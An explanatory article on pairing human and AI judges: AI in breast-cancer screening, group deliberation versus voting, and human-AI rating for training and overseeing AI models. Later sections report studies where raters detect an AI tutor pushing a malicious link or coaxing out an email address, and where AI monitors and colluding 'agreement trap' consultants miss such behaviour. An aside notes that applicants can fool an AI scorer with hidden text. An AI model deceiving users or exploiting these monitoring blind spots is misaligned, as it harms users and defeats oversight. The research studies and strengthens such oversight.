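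The AI group had 82 interval cancers (1.55 per 1,000 women) and the standard group had 93 (1.76 per 1,000). This 12% reduction could be due to chance, since the margin of error runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The result met the trial's goal of showing that the AI design was not more than 20% worse. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, and Lund University reports that the AI design cut reading by 44%.

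The AI design also found 29% more cancers at screening, 6.4 per 1,000 women against 5.0. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, interprets this as a real benefit rather than overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. Supporting that view, most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. But the AI group had 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 found at screening and only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers, so most of the additional cancers would not otherwise have been diagnosed within two years. Some would probably have been found at a later screening, and others might never have caused symptoms.

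The same doubt applies to the trial's sensitivity figures, 80.5% with the AI and 73.8% without, because sensitivity rises whenever screening finds more cancers, including ones that would have done no harm. Even with no change in interval cancers, finding 6.4 cancers per 1,000 would have raised sensitivity to about 78%.

MASAI suggests that radiologists are less likely to dismiss an AI's early detections if they see them while forming their own opinion, rather than afterwards as a disagreement to settle. The trial can't confirm this because it changed both the number of readers and what they saw. Showing the AI's marks early also exposes readers to automation bias, although the unchanged specificity suggests that they didn't simply accept every mark.

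### Could arbitration keep more of the early cancers?

One proposal is to give the AI the woman's earlier images. Google's AI used only the current images, while the arbitrators could compare them with earlier ones. Earlier images were available for 75% of the 93 dismissed cancers, compared with 51% of all arbitrated cases in the AI arm. Arbitrators may have dismissed some of these cancers because they saw no change. An AI that made the same comparison might raise fewer false alarms about old, harmless features, and doctors would then have less reason to assume that it had missed something in the earlier images.

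Better explanations might also help. The AI drew boxes around suspicious areas but did not show its confidence level or the type of abnormality. Warren and colleagues suggest adding both. They also suggest reducing the number of false marks, since the dismissed cancers had more than twice as many as cancers in general. They did not test any of these changes.

Explanations are of limited use if there is nothing for a doctor to see. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked back at the screening images of 119 women with interval cancers and found no visible sign of cancer in 69% of them. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, a smaller review of 46 interval cancers on three-dimensional mammograms, reported no visible sign in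 41%. The AI marked the right place in 16 of the 46 and the wrong place in 11.

A better AI doesn't necessarily find more interval cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares two versions of the AI used in MASAI. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but to only 44.5% of interval cancers, almost the same as the older version's 45.0%.

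A different panel of arbitrators would decide some cases differently. In Warren and colleagues' human arm, the new arbitrators dismissed 26 of the 352 cancer cases that the original screening had recalled, even though both sets of arbitrators had the same images and opinions. But there is little sign that another panel of similar readers would keep many more of the early cancers. The two London centres had different readers and different rules about which cases to arbitrate, and their AI arms kept 10% and 7% of interval cancers after arbitration.

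Ordering another test may be more promising than asking for another opinion on the same image. Warren and colleagues mention recalling women without arbitration after the AI's most confident alarms, or offering some women additional scans or an earlier follow-up. An ultrasound or MRI scan could show a cancer that no arbitrator can find on the mammogram. A clinic would have to limit such tests to the strongest alarms, because most of the women the AI flags are healthy.

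A much larger British trial, EDITH, has begun recruiting and will invite nearly 700,000 women, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026). In one group the AI replaces the second reader, in another it sorts the scans, and the third gets standard double reading, according to the trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer*. The Health Research Authority, which oversees health research in England, states that standard human arbitration will make the final decisions. Detecting a cancer that only the AI flags will therefore still depend on arbitrators who may not be able to see it. Women are screened every three years, so it will take about that long to count the interval cancers that the arbitrators miss.

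## Does discussion work better than a rule?

Doctors who arbitrate breast scans mostly choose between opinions others have already recorded. In deliberation, panel members exchange reasons and information before they decide, and any of them can change their mind.

The argument for discussion is that it can bring out the reasons behind people's verdicts, while a vote or an average uses only the verdicts. C's score of 2 lowers the grant proposal's average by the same amount whether C knows the registry's policy or dislikes the applicant. A discussion would quickly show which. It might also show that the reviewers had answered different questions, with A and B scoring the science and C scoring whether the project could go ahead. Discussion can also produce an option that no score expresses, such as a grant that the funder pays only once the registry has agreed in writing.

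However, people in a discussion often give way to a majority or a confident colleague, regardless of who is right. Meetings also take up everyone's time, and members' judgements are no longer independent once they have talked.

### How often must the right side win the argument?

The standard panel gives a rough idea of how good a discussion has to be. If its three people vote without talking, they are right 89.6% of the time. Two people who are wrong outvote one who is right in 9.6% of cases, and two who are right outvote one who is wrong in 38.4%. Suppose discussion changes the result only when the lone dissenter wins the others over. Then:

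change in accuracy = 0.096 × (how often a dissenter who is right prevails) − 0.384 × (how often a dissenter who is wrong prevails)

Discussion therefore helps only if dissenters prevail more than four times as often when they are right as when they are wrong. If they prevail half the time when right and a tenth of the time when wrong, accuracy rises to 90.6%. If they prevail a fifth of the time in both cases, it falls to 83.8%.

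The odds against C are longer, because A, B and the AI all disagree with C. On a checkable question, a dissenter in this position would have to persuade the others 36 times as often when right as when wrong. A dissenter can't achieve that ratio through eloquence, but might by presenting a fact that the others can check.

Without such facts, the size of the majority can settle the argument. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports on panels of language models that judged debates. In three-judge panels of similar models, judges in the minority were far more likely to switch than judges in the majority, and being in the majority mattered more than being right. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels from 58% to 64% when the models were diverse. When the models were similar, accuracy went from 51% to 48%, a difference that could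 be due to chance.

The timing of the vote can also matter. In simulations from *You All Need to Hear This* (2026), groups often began with a majority for the better option, switched to the worse one as they heard arguments for it, and switched back if enough supporters of the better option had held out. A panel that voted while the worse option was ahead would have made a better choice without any discussion.

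### Facts that only one member has

The hidden profile, which the psychologists Stasser and Titus introduced in 1985, is the usual laboratory test of whether groups share what they know. The experimenters divide the facts about several options among the members so that only someone with all the facts can tell which option is best.

Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, gave such a task to 281 groups of five people. Each group had ten minutes in a text chat to choose one of three fictional cities for a sports event. If each fact in a city's favour counts as +1 and each fact against it as −1, Eldoron scores 6 points on the full set of facts, Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0. But on every member's own fact sheet, Myloria scores 3 and neither of the other cities scores more than 2. Members who followed their own sheets would all vote for Myloria, so no set of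 voting weights could change the result.

Some groups had no help. Others got a written reminder to share information, a human moderator, or OpenAI's GPT-4o as moderator. The moderators had no information about the cities.

| Help | Groups in which every member added a new fact | Groups that chose Eldoron | Groups in which a tally of the facts mentioned favoured Eldoron |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 31% | 60% |
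| Written reminder | 44% | 21% | 48% |
| Human moderator | 47% | 30% | 47% |
| GPT-4o as moderator | 61% | 23% | 63% |

Groups with GPT-4o mentioned about three more of the thirty facts than groups without help, probably because the model kept asking silent members by name to contribute. The groups it helped did not choose better, and the differences in the share that chose Eldoron could easily be due to chance.

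The last column shows that adding up the facts that came out in the chat would have picked Eldoron about twice as often as the unaided groups did, and nearly three times as often as the groups with GPT-4o. The comparison favours the tally, since the researchers used the same scoring to define the best city, and a group might reasonably care more about transport than about humidity. Still, the groups seem to have leaned towards their original favourite, Myloria, as their choices depended 86% more strongly on its points than on Eldoron's. A panel might do better to use discussion to collect the facts and a rule to add them up.

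A later experiment had better results. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three candidates for a university post. Each candidate had ten ratings. All three members saw the same four, and each member also saw two that the others did not. In two thirds of the groups, OpenAI's GPT-5 followed the chat without access to the ratings. When it judged that a message would help, it summed up the discussion, prompted a quiet member or argued for another candidate.

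All three members chose the best candidate in 56.5% of the groups with GPT-5 and 32.6% of the groups without it. The figure was the same whether GPT-5 wrote to the whole group or privately to each member, although people preferred the group messages.

Each member's own information favoured a different candidate, so choosing among the three at random would have found the best one a third of the time. Unaided discussion did no better on the study's measure, which counted a group as wrong unless all three members agreed. That measure may also overstate how much GPT-5 helped. Groups with its help were much more likely to agree unanimously, so part of the gain may come from persuading one dissenter to join two members who were already right. Even with help, groups left most of their private knowledge unused. Of the six private ratings of the best candidate, they mentioned an average of 1.7 without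 help, 1.9 with private messages and 2.3 with shared ones.

The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain their results. Córdova and colleagues used a newer model, let it choose when to contribute and had it challenge early agreement, whereas GPT-4o in the city task wrote every 90 seconds. Their task was also easier in one respect, because the members had reason to disagree from the start, while everyone in the city task had reason to prefer the same wrong answer. If that difference matters, discussion is more promising for a panel that is already split, like the one with C on it, than for a panel that agrees because nobody has mentioned the decisive facts.

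### Judging first, then talking

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to let group members exchange reasons without the social pressure. Members answer separately and anonymously. A moderator sends everyone a summary of the answers and the reasons for them, and the members revise their answers in private. After a few rounds, the group typically takes the median of the final answers.

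There is good evidence for answering separately first. In *The Contingent Wisdom of Dyads*, Minson, Mueller and Larrick (2017) compared the numerical estimates pairs of people reached through discussion with the average of their separate answers. On questions with a wide range of possible answers, discussion helped by removing very large errors. On questions with naturally limited answers, such as percentages, discussion after separate estimates was about as accurate as averaging. But pairs who hadn't first made their own estimates were less accurate on both kinds of question, because they considered too narrow a range of answers. The benefit of discussion on wide-ranging questions might be smaller in a larger panel, which could use the median to limit the effect of a wild guess.

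Exchanging answers alone seems to help less than exchanging reasons. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, tested this on groups of three small language models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The models estimated from a photograph how many plastic disks a jar held. In one version they saw one another's estimates and revised their own, as in a Delphi round without reasons. In another they discussed the question in short messages until they agreed. Seeing the other estimates improved accuracy, and discussion improved it further. The agreed estimate was typically off by a factor of about 2.5, compared with 2.8 for the average of the same three models' first estimates. Groups of copies of one model gained nothing from discussion.

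Discussion also beat averaging when the models forecast 44 results at the 2026 football World Cup and when they rated 100 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. The gain on the papers was small, and accuracy for the papers meant agreement with the human reviewers' decisions.

### Discussion against a rule on the same questions

Researchers have often compared discussion with averaging in groups of people. *Wise teamwork* (2021) covers 969 face-to-face discussions and finds that the result depends on the group's calibration, with discussion working better when the members who sound most confident are also the most likely to be right. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, two of the researchers, Ike Silver and Barbara Mellers, advise building teams of self-aware people. The same reasoning counts against bringing an AI that guesses confidently into a discussion.

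What people discuss also matters. ScienceAlert describes three experiments by Barrera-Lemarchand's team, with 900 people and questions such as how many steps a monument has. The researchers told some groups to share their estimates and average them, and others to split the question into parts, such as the number of floors and the steps per floor, and work out an answer from those. The groups that split the question were more accurate than the groups that averaged, and more accurate than individuals who used the same method alone. A meeting in which people only bargain between their first estimates takes longer than averaging them and gives much the same result.

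A majority vote misses mistakes that only a minority of judges notice independently. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) had panels of language models look for faulty steps in written reasoning. In mixed panels, a majority vote caught only 38 to 63% of the faults, though most of the steps it flagged were faulty. Accepting any single model's flag caught more faults but raised more false alarms. In panels of mostly weaker models, a moderated discussion caught slightly fewer faults than accepting any single flag, but a larger share of its flags were right. In the discussion, a model could show the others a fault it had found, and they could reject flags that seemed wrong.

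Few experiments compare discussion with a rule in groups that include both people and an AI. *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, by Natali, Marconi and colleagues, reports the closest one, which is very small. In it, 46 students solved 19 logic puzzles, alone or in teams, with advice from a simulated chatbot that was right on 13 of them. Everyone first answered alone and stated how confident they were. Four teams then discussed each puzzle for a minute, saw the chatbot's answer and had another minute to choose a final answer.

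A vote that weighted each member's first answer by confidence would have got 38 of these teams' 76 answers wrong. The teams got 32 wrong after discussion and 19 wrong after the chatbot's advice. Natali and colleagues conclude that talking to peers improves people's performance most, but in these four teams discussion removed 6 errors and the stage with the chatbot removed 13. That stage also included more discussion, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the chatbot from the effect of talking. Teams that saw the chatbot's answer before they talked finished with 79% right, compared with 75% for the teams that talked first, 69% for individuals with the chatbot and 68% for the chatbot alone. There were too few teams for this to be firm evidence that either order is better.

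### Groups that have an AI's answer in front of them

Students in teams were less likely than those working alone to drop a correct answer because the chatbot gave a wrong one. An earlier and larger experiment found the opposite tendency. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) asked 93 individuals and 92 groups of two or three to predict whether defendants would reoffend within two years. All of them saw predictions from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that several US states have used.

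| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 55.3% | 57.8% |
| Agreed with COMPAS when it was right | 63% | 76% |
| Agreed with COMPAS when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |

The difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance. Groups followed COMPAS more often than individuals did, by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong, so talking did not help them spot its mistakes. In the chat logs, some groups that could not agree decided to go with COMPAS, which may partly explain this. COMPAS then acted as the tie-breaker, but it had already influenced the group members, unlike a human tie-breaker who judges the case independently.

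Differences between the tasks may explain why the two experiments had different results. The students each committed to an answer before they saw the chatbot's, whereas COMPAS's prediction was on the screen from the start. A group member can also demonstrate the solution to a logic puzzle to the others, but can't demonstrate in a chat that a defendant will reoffend. A dissenter who is right about a puzzle therefore has a large advantage over one who is wrong.

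Groups did have one advantage in the COMPAS experiment. Individuals were 14 percentage points less accurate on Black defendants than on White ones, but for groups the gap was only 1.8 points. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment on child protection, hints at something similar. Teams of professionals made decisions with the help of an algorithm, and larger teams had greater gains in equity, although the researchers detected no gain in efficiency. They also observed that team discussion encouraged people to keep using the algorithm. Teams made all the decisions, so the study can't show how individuals would have done.

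### An AI that argues the other side

One remedy for easy agreement is a devil's advocate, someone whose job is to argue against whatever the group is inclined to do. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) points out that when a person does this job, their arguments lack authenticity and they risk losing the group's acceptance. A language model avoids the second problem because it has no place in the group to lose. But objections it was instructed to make are no more authentic than a person's, and it will object to good decisions as readily as to bad ones.

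In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil’s Advocate* (2024), Chiang, Lu and colleagues tested four versions of an AI devil's advocate on 120 groups, again with predictions of reoffending. People first made their own prediction, then saw the answer of an AI called RiskComp, discussed the case and voted. The devil's advocate, an early OpenAI model, argued against either RiskComp or the group's initial majority. It either raised three critical points at the start or replied to people throughout the discussion.

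Of the four versions of the devil's advocate, only the one that argued against RiskComp throughout made groups more accurate than having no devil's advocate. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, or at most about 7 percentage points for a yes-or-no prediction. It was barely statistically significant, and with four versions tested, one could reach significance by chance.

The researchers had also deliberately left Black defendants with fewer than ten previous offences out of RiskComp's training data, which made it less reliable on those cases. The successful devil's advocate helped mainly on the other cases, not on these, where the group most needed a challenge. Groups that used it rated their own performance and teamwork lowest, even though they were the most accurate. An organisation that chose between these versions by staff preference would probably have rejected the only one that worked.

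Unlike a devil's advocate, C believes the objection and has a particular reason for it, so the panel learns something about this proposal from the fact that C objects. An advocate who objects to everything can only help by prompting the others to look again.

An AI could also join the discussion as an ordinary member. Chiang and colleagues cite work by Zheng and colleagues in which an AI could discuss and vote on equal terms, but people gave it a secondary role because it took little part in the group's exchanges. Córdova and colleagues mention an experiment in which professionals at one company developed product ideas. Individuals with an AI did about as well as teams, but teams with an AI did not do significantly better than teams without one.

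The evidence is more encouraging on whether people and AI together find options that neither would find alone, though it comes from a game without discussion. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search*, Li, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) had a series of players guess a hidden word and scored each guess by how close it was in meaning. Each player saw the best guess so far. Mixed series of people and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored higher on average than series of only people or only AI. The AI on its own nearly always searched close to the current best guess and got stuck, while people were more willing to try unrelated words. People alone caught up with the mixed series by the final rounds, so mixing mainly made the search faster.

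### The grant decided twice

In the opening grant example, an override decides the outcome in seconds, without anyone contacting the registry. If the AI's judgement prevails, the project is funded because the AI's score of 5 is above the funding line of 4.2. If the funder gives C a veto, the project is not funded.

A structured procedure borrows its separate answers and private revision from Delphi:

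1. A, B, C and the AI each submit a score, the main reason for it and the probability that the registry will release its records. As before, A and B say 70%, the AI 80% and C 5%.
2. A programme officer circulates the reasons without names. A and B learn that somebody on the panel has worked with the registry and expects a refusal. As before, the AI finds no other source of records in the application.
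3. The panel looks for the fact that would change the most scores, which is plainly the registry's answer, and the officer writes to ask.
4. Everyone revises in private. The AI scores the proposal afresh with the registry's reply but without the reviewers' scores, so that it can't simply echo them.
5. The funder averages the final scores.

If the registry refuses, the scores might fall to 2, 2, 2 and 3, an average of 2.25. If it agrees, C's score might rise to 4 while the others stay at 5, an average of 4.75. Whichever decision the panel reaches, it will have a reason that it lacked before.

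Suppose the grant costs $100,000 and the funder values the finished project at $150,000 if the records arrive and at nothing if they don't. If the probability of release is p, funding at once is worth 150,000p − 100,000 on average. Sending the letter first and funding only after a yes is worth 50,000p on average, if the reply is reliable and the delay does no harm.

| Probability of release | Fund now | Reject now | Ask first |
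|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (the AI) | $20,000 | $0 | $40,000 |
| 70% (A and B) | $5,000 | $0 | $35,000 |
| 5% (C) | −$92,500 | $0 | $2,500 |

Asking the registry is the best choice in every row. The panel members can agree to ask even though they disagree about what the registry will say. A grant conditional on the registry's written consent has the same value as asking and also lets the applicant start preparing, but nobody could have proposed it by entering a number from 1 to 6.

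The letter and the extra round of scoring might take a few hours of people's time and a few weeks of waiting. That is easily justified for a $100,000 grant but impossible for every one of several thousand applications, or for a doctor who must decide tonight. An override adds no work or delay, so it suits cases where the stakes are small or no further facts are available.

The two methods can be manipulated in different ways. If the AI's score prevails, an applicant only has to fool the AI, for example with hidden text. If one reviewer has a veto, a reviewer who is the applicant's rival can use it without giving a reason. In a discussion, a persuasive reviewer can mislead the others, or raise one doubt after another until the deadline passes. The structured procedure makes bluffing harder because it turns an objection into a claim that somebody can check and keeps the first scores on record.

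Discussion also teaches the funder more. The registry's reply will apply to the next proposal that needs the same records. By checking the stated probabilities against replies like this one, the funder will gradually learn whether C's strong objections deserve extra weight. After an override in the AI's favour, the funder learns the answer only when the project succeeds or stalls, and after a veto it may never find out.

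The procedure depends on having somebody outside the group to write to for an answer. If C had objected that the project was unoriginal, the reviewers could have explained what they meant by originality, and might have found that they meant different things. Nobody outside the group could then have shown them who was right, and the final scores would have depended partly on who argued best.

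## Can combined panels help to train and oversee AI systems?

AI developers also need panels, because they use ratings of their models' answers to train and test the models. The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). As *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes it, people rank several answers to the same request, and the developer combines the rankings if more than one person ranked the same answers. The developer then trains a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, and trains the main model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

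Rating errors can therefore spread to the model being trained. If raters tend to accept invented references that look convincing, the model learns to invent them. People also miss more errors as answers get longer and more technical. An AI rater is faster than people and often more accurate, but it may fail to notice the mistakes of the model it rates, since even models from different companies tend to make the same ones.

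Bridgers, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe two ways to use human and AI raters together. Hybridization combines ratings that people and an AI have made separately, for example by choosing whose rating to use for each case. In rater assistance, an AI advises people before they rate.

### A test on factual accuracy

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked human raters and an AI rater whether each of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini was accurate. The AI rater searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. Its most common verdict became its rating, and the share of usable attempts that agreed with that verdict became its confidence. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for a majority of the people who rated each sentence.

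Routing means sending each case to whichever judge is more likely to get it right. Here, the people's majority decided whenever the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, as it was for 280 sentences. On those, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the majority 71.3%. Routing therefore gained about 30 correct ratings and raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the cut-off using the same sentences, which may slightly overstate the result, though a range of other cut-offs also gave higher accuracy than the AI alone.

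They then gave separate groups of raters nine forms of help. Only one clearly improved individual accuracy on the 280 sentences, from 69.3% to 73.3%. In that one, people saw the AI's search results and quotations from sources, but not its reasoning or verdict. People who also saw the reasoning and verdict did better when the AI was right, but significantly worse when it was wrong.

When a majority of people with this evidence decided the 280 sentences, overall accuracy reached 91.3%. Practice may explain part of that gain, because people from the earlier experiments could take part again. In a later round, the accuracy of individuals without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The evidence no longer made a reliable difference, and seeing the AI's full output with its confidence made people less accurate. Routing sentences to unaided people still worked, and overall accuracy was 90.3%.

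### The same idea on harder questions

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested whether this success would carry over to other tasks. They collected 1,886 questions from nine sources, including graduate-level science, logic puzzles, long stories and fact-finding. For some questions, the rater read a transcript and had to say whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. More than 420 people took part, none recruited for expertise in the subjects. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, which answered each question 20 times.

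The researchers set aside one source that the AI found too easy, fitted the routing rules on 40% of the remaining questions, and tested them on the other 952. The human majority vote was right 49.9% of the time, the AI 68.9%, and the best routing rule 69.3%. That rule's gain over the AI alone was about four questions, and the study was far too small to distinguish it from chance.

People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so there was little to gain. Perfect routing would still have raised accuracy to about 78%, but the AI's confidence did not show which questions those were. On the suspicious-behaviour transcripts, GPT-5-mini was as confident when wrong as when right, so correcting its calibration would not have helped.

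Low confidence was also less useful than in the factual test, where people did much better than the AI on the sentences it was unsure about. The questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident were hard for both people and the AI. The people's majority answer was right 35.2% of the time, and the AI's was right 37.7% of the time.

The researchers also tried helping people on 122 of these hard questions, by showing them the AI's two most likely answers with short explanations:

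| | All 122 questions | 46 the AI got right | 76 the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals without help | 28.4% | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| Individuals shown two answers | 38.3% | 60.9% | 24.6% |

About two thirds of the improvement came from questions the AI got right, and the improvement on the others could be due to chance. People adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

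The help improved a panel's accuracy much less than an individual's. The majority's accuracy rose only from 35.2% to 38.5%, since voting had already removed some individual errors. Perfect routing between the AI and the unaided majority would have got 53.3% right, compared with 51.6% when the majority had help, so the help did not make people more useful as a check on the AI.

In another arrangement, GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine smaller ones, asked people about the ones it was unsure of, and assembled the final answer. This helped with questions that required a chain of separate facts, but it gave the wrong answer on all 17 of the suspicious-behaviour transcripts in the hard set. In one of these, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. GPT-5-mini turned the transcript into ten questions about weeds, groundcover and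 cats. It never asked whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, and people can't catch a problem that the AI leaves out of its questions.

### A larger test with the same difficulty

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, used 3,957 items and 416 raters. They chose tasks because AI models still made many mistakes on them, such as spotting dangerous plans by AI agents. The majority of human raters was right on 62.5% of items, and Anthropic's Sonnet was right on 65.3%.

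People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of items, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. Perfect routing would therefore have reached 78.0% accuracy. The researchers tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human–AI pairing. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of the better single source.

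They also tried routing by content, using the earlier study's findings about where people do better. In that study, people were good at noticing an assistant coaxing someone to share an email address, while GPT-5-mini was better at noticing suspicious links. Routing by content kept more of the people's good corrections than one of the confidence methods, but it overruled the AI more often when the AI was right.

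Help from the AI again made people less useful where the AI was wrong. They were right on 36.7% of the items Sonnet got wrong when they had no help, but on 20.6% after seeing several possible answers from Sonnet. People recognised 89.7% of detailed dangerous plans as unsafe without help, 81.2% with this help, and 84.9% with a version of the subtask method. The researchers did not treat these comparisons as a controlled experiment, so differences between the groups of raters may explain some of the change.

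A person was still a better partner for an AI than a second AI was. People's errors had a correlation of 0.41 with a model's, while Sonnet's errors had a correlation of 0.60 with Gemini's. The panel contains useful information, but nobody yet has a reliable way to tell when to use the human opinions.

### Finding the labels that people should check

Training requires a great many preference labels, each recording which of two answers is better. Paying people for all of them is expensive, so some developers let an AI label most pairs and send people only the doubtful ones. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, use a reward model to find the doubtful ones:

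1. An AI labels every pair.
2. The developer trains a reward model on those labels. It gives each answer a score r, and the probability that A is better than B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).
3. The system ranks the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with the AI's label.
4. It reverses the labels the reward model disagrees with most, asks people about the next most doubtful ones, and keeps the labels with strong agreement.
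5. The developer trains a new reward model on the kept and corrected labels, and repeats the process.

Suppose the AI preferred answer A, but the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 2.0. Those scores imply only a 31% chance that A is better, so the AI's label is suspect. A reward model can disagree with a label it was trained on because it learns the general pattern across all the labels, and that label may not fit the pattern.

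On two preference datasets, one about chat answers and one about summaries, this method matched full human labelling with 6 to 7% of the human work. Models trained on the resulting labels did better than models trained on all the human labels. One plausible reason is that the method selects cleaner examples, while a full set of human labels includes careless mistakes.

The method can miss a consistent bias in the AI's labels. If the AI always prefers longer answers, for example, the reward model will learn that preference, and the biased labels will look normal. The researchers have people check a sample of the labels that look safest, but the sample is less than 0.1% of the data. This check would probably reveal an AI that had misunderstood the task, but not one with a mild, consistent bias.

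*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) also uses human labels to guide the AI raters. When the reward model gets a human-checked pair wrong, the system looks for up to eight similar pairs. Several AI models then label those pairs, using related human-labelled examples as a guide. After eight rounds, the process continued without people and produced 26 million usable pairs. The largest reward model trained on them beat every other open reward model on seven benchmarks. Tests that left out parts of the process indicated that the human labels mattered, though people had checked only a tiny share of the final data.

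### Choosing among several experts

Neither labelling system decides which person should look at a doubtful case. That choice matters when one rater knows medicine and another knows tax law. Learning to defer is a family of methods that train a system either to answer a case itself or to pass it to an expert. With several experts, the system also learns which one to ask. According to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), Verma and colleagues extended one of the main single-expert methods to several experts in 2023.

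In a simple version, the system picks the judge with the lowest expected cost:

expected cost = chance of a mistake × cost of a mistake + fee

Suppose an AI is 70% likely to be right on a case and costs nothing, a general doctor is 80% likely and costs $5, and a specialist is 95% likely and costs $40. If a mistake costs $100, the expected costs are $30, $25 and $45, so the system sends the case to the general doctor. If a mistake costs $1,000, the expected costs are $300, $205 and $90, so the system sends the case to the specialist.

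The hard part is learning those probabilities for each new case. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) points out that the usual training methods need every expert's answer on every training example, and proposes asking only some of them. *When More Experts Hurt* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding experts can make the system's own predictions worse, because the system has difficulty learning which experts to rely on. The paper's method picks one reliable expert for each training case, based on confidence and correctness, which makes the problem more like learning to defer to one person. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) addresses another difficulty. If a few experts are the best choice for most cases, the system gets little practice at recognising the rare cases that need someone else.

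*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) describes a different approach that needs no trained router. The AI first lists the answers it finds plausible, and the system then chooses the expert with the best record at telling those answers apart. If the AI has narrowed a diagnosis to flu or pneumonia, a doctor who distinguishes the two very well can be a better choice than one with higher overall accuracy. But the score counts only past cases in which both the correct answer and the expert's answer were on the list. A doctor who often mistakes flu for a cold would not lose points for it in this example, because a cold is not on the list. That seems like a flaw if the doctor can name any disease.

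In most of this work, the system sends each case to one expert, but *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) mentions a version that can choose several. A developer would then need a rule for combining their answers. Experts' abilities can also change with practice. Jain and colleagues, whose own raters improved by more than seven percentage points this way, criticise the standard methods for treating a person's ability as fixed.

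### AI consultants that can change their minds

Another way to help a weaker judge is debate, in which two stronger AIs defend opposite answers and the judge picks a winner. Debate should help if a lie is harder to defend than to expose. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, showing people two opposing AI arguments did not improve their accuracy, but the AI had not been trained to debate and the arguments were long.

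*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which two AI consultants can concede to each other. They first answer a question separately. If they disagree, each looks for the crux, the premise or step that the disagreement depends on. Each then states how confident it is and either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a judge reads the exchange and gives the final answer.

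The researchers tested this on 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions on which exactly one consultant had started with the right answer. The judges were two small AI models. The table gives average accuracy:

| | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Both pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge without help | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
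| Judge after reading separate arguments | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Judge after disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Better consultant alone | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate by 12.9 percentage points overall, but debate was a weak baseline. One side always had the right answer, so a judge who tossed a coin would have scored 50%. Following the better consultant, Claude or Kimi, would have been more accurate on average than disagreement resolution, which beat the better consultant only for the second pair.

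The judge also had little to decide. The consultants reached agreement on at least 96% of the questions, and in one analysis the judge accepted their agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. The result therefore depended almost entirely on whether the consultants persuaded each other of the right answer or a wrong one. Jiang and colleagues call agreement on a wrong answer an "agreement trap".

That is a serious limitation for oversight, which is needed partly because the consultants may be untrustworthy. The researchers assume that the consultants are honest, and think debate is similarly vulnerable if they are not. But a debate keeps a second answer in front of the judge, whereas two AIs with the same blind spot could agree at once. Debate also did slightly better than disagreement resolution when the judges were stronger. No people took part, so it is unclear whether a human panel would question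 an agreed answer more often than the small models did.

### What a majority label hides

Developers usually reduce several people's ratings to one label, then use it to train a model or test a router. If six of ten people rate an answer harmless and four rate it harmful, the majority label is "harmless", just as it would be if all ten had agreed. The four may have been careless, or they may have recognised an insult that the other six had never heard, in which case the label is wrong.

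Keeping the proportions preserves some of this information. If six out of ten people prefer answer A to answer B, the reward model's formula matches that split when A's score is ln(6/4), or about 0.41, higher than B's. If the developer records only that A won, training pushes the scores further apart, as though everyone had preferred A. The proportions don't show who disagreed or why. To learn that, the developer also has to keep each person's reason and any relevant background, such as the dialect they speak.

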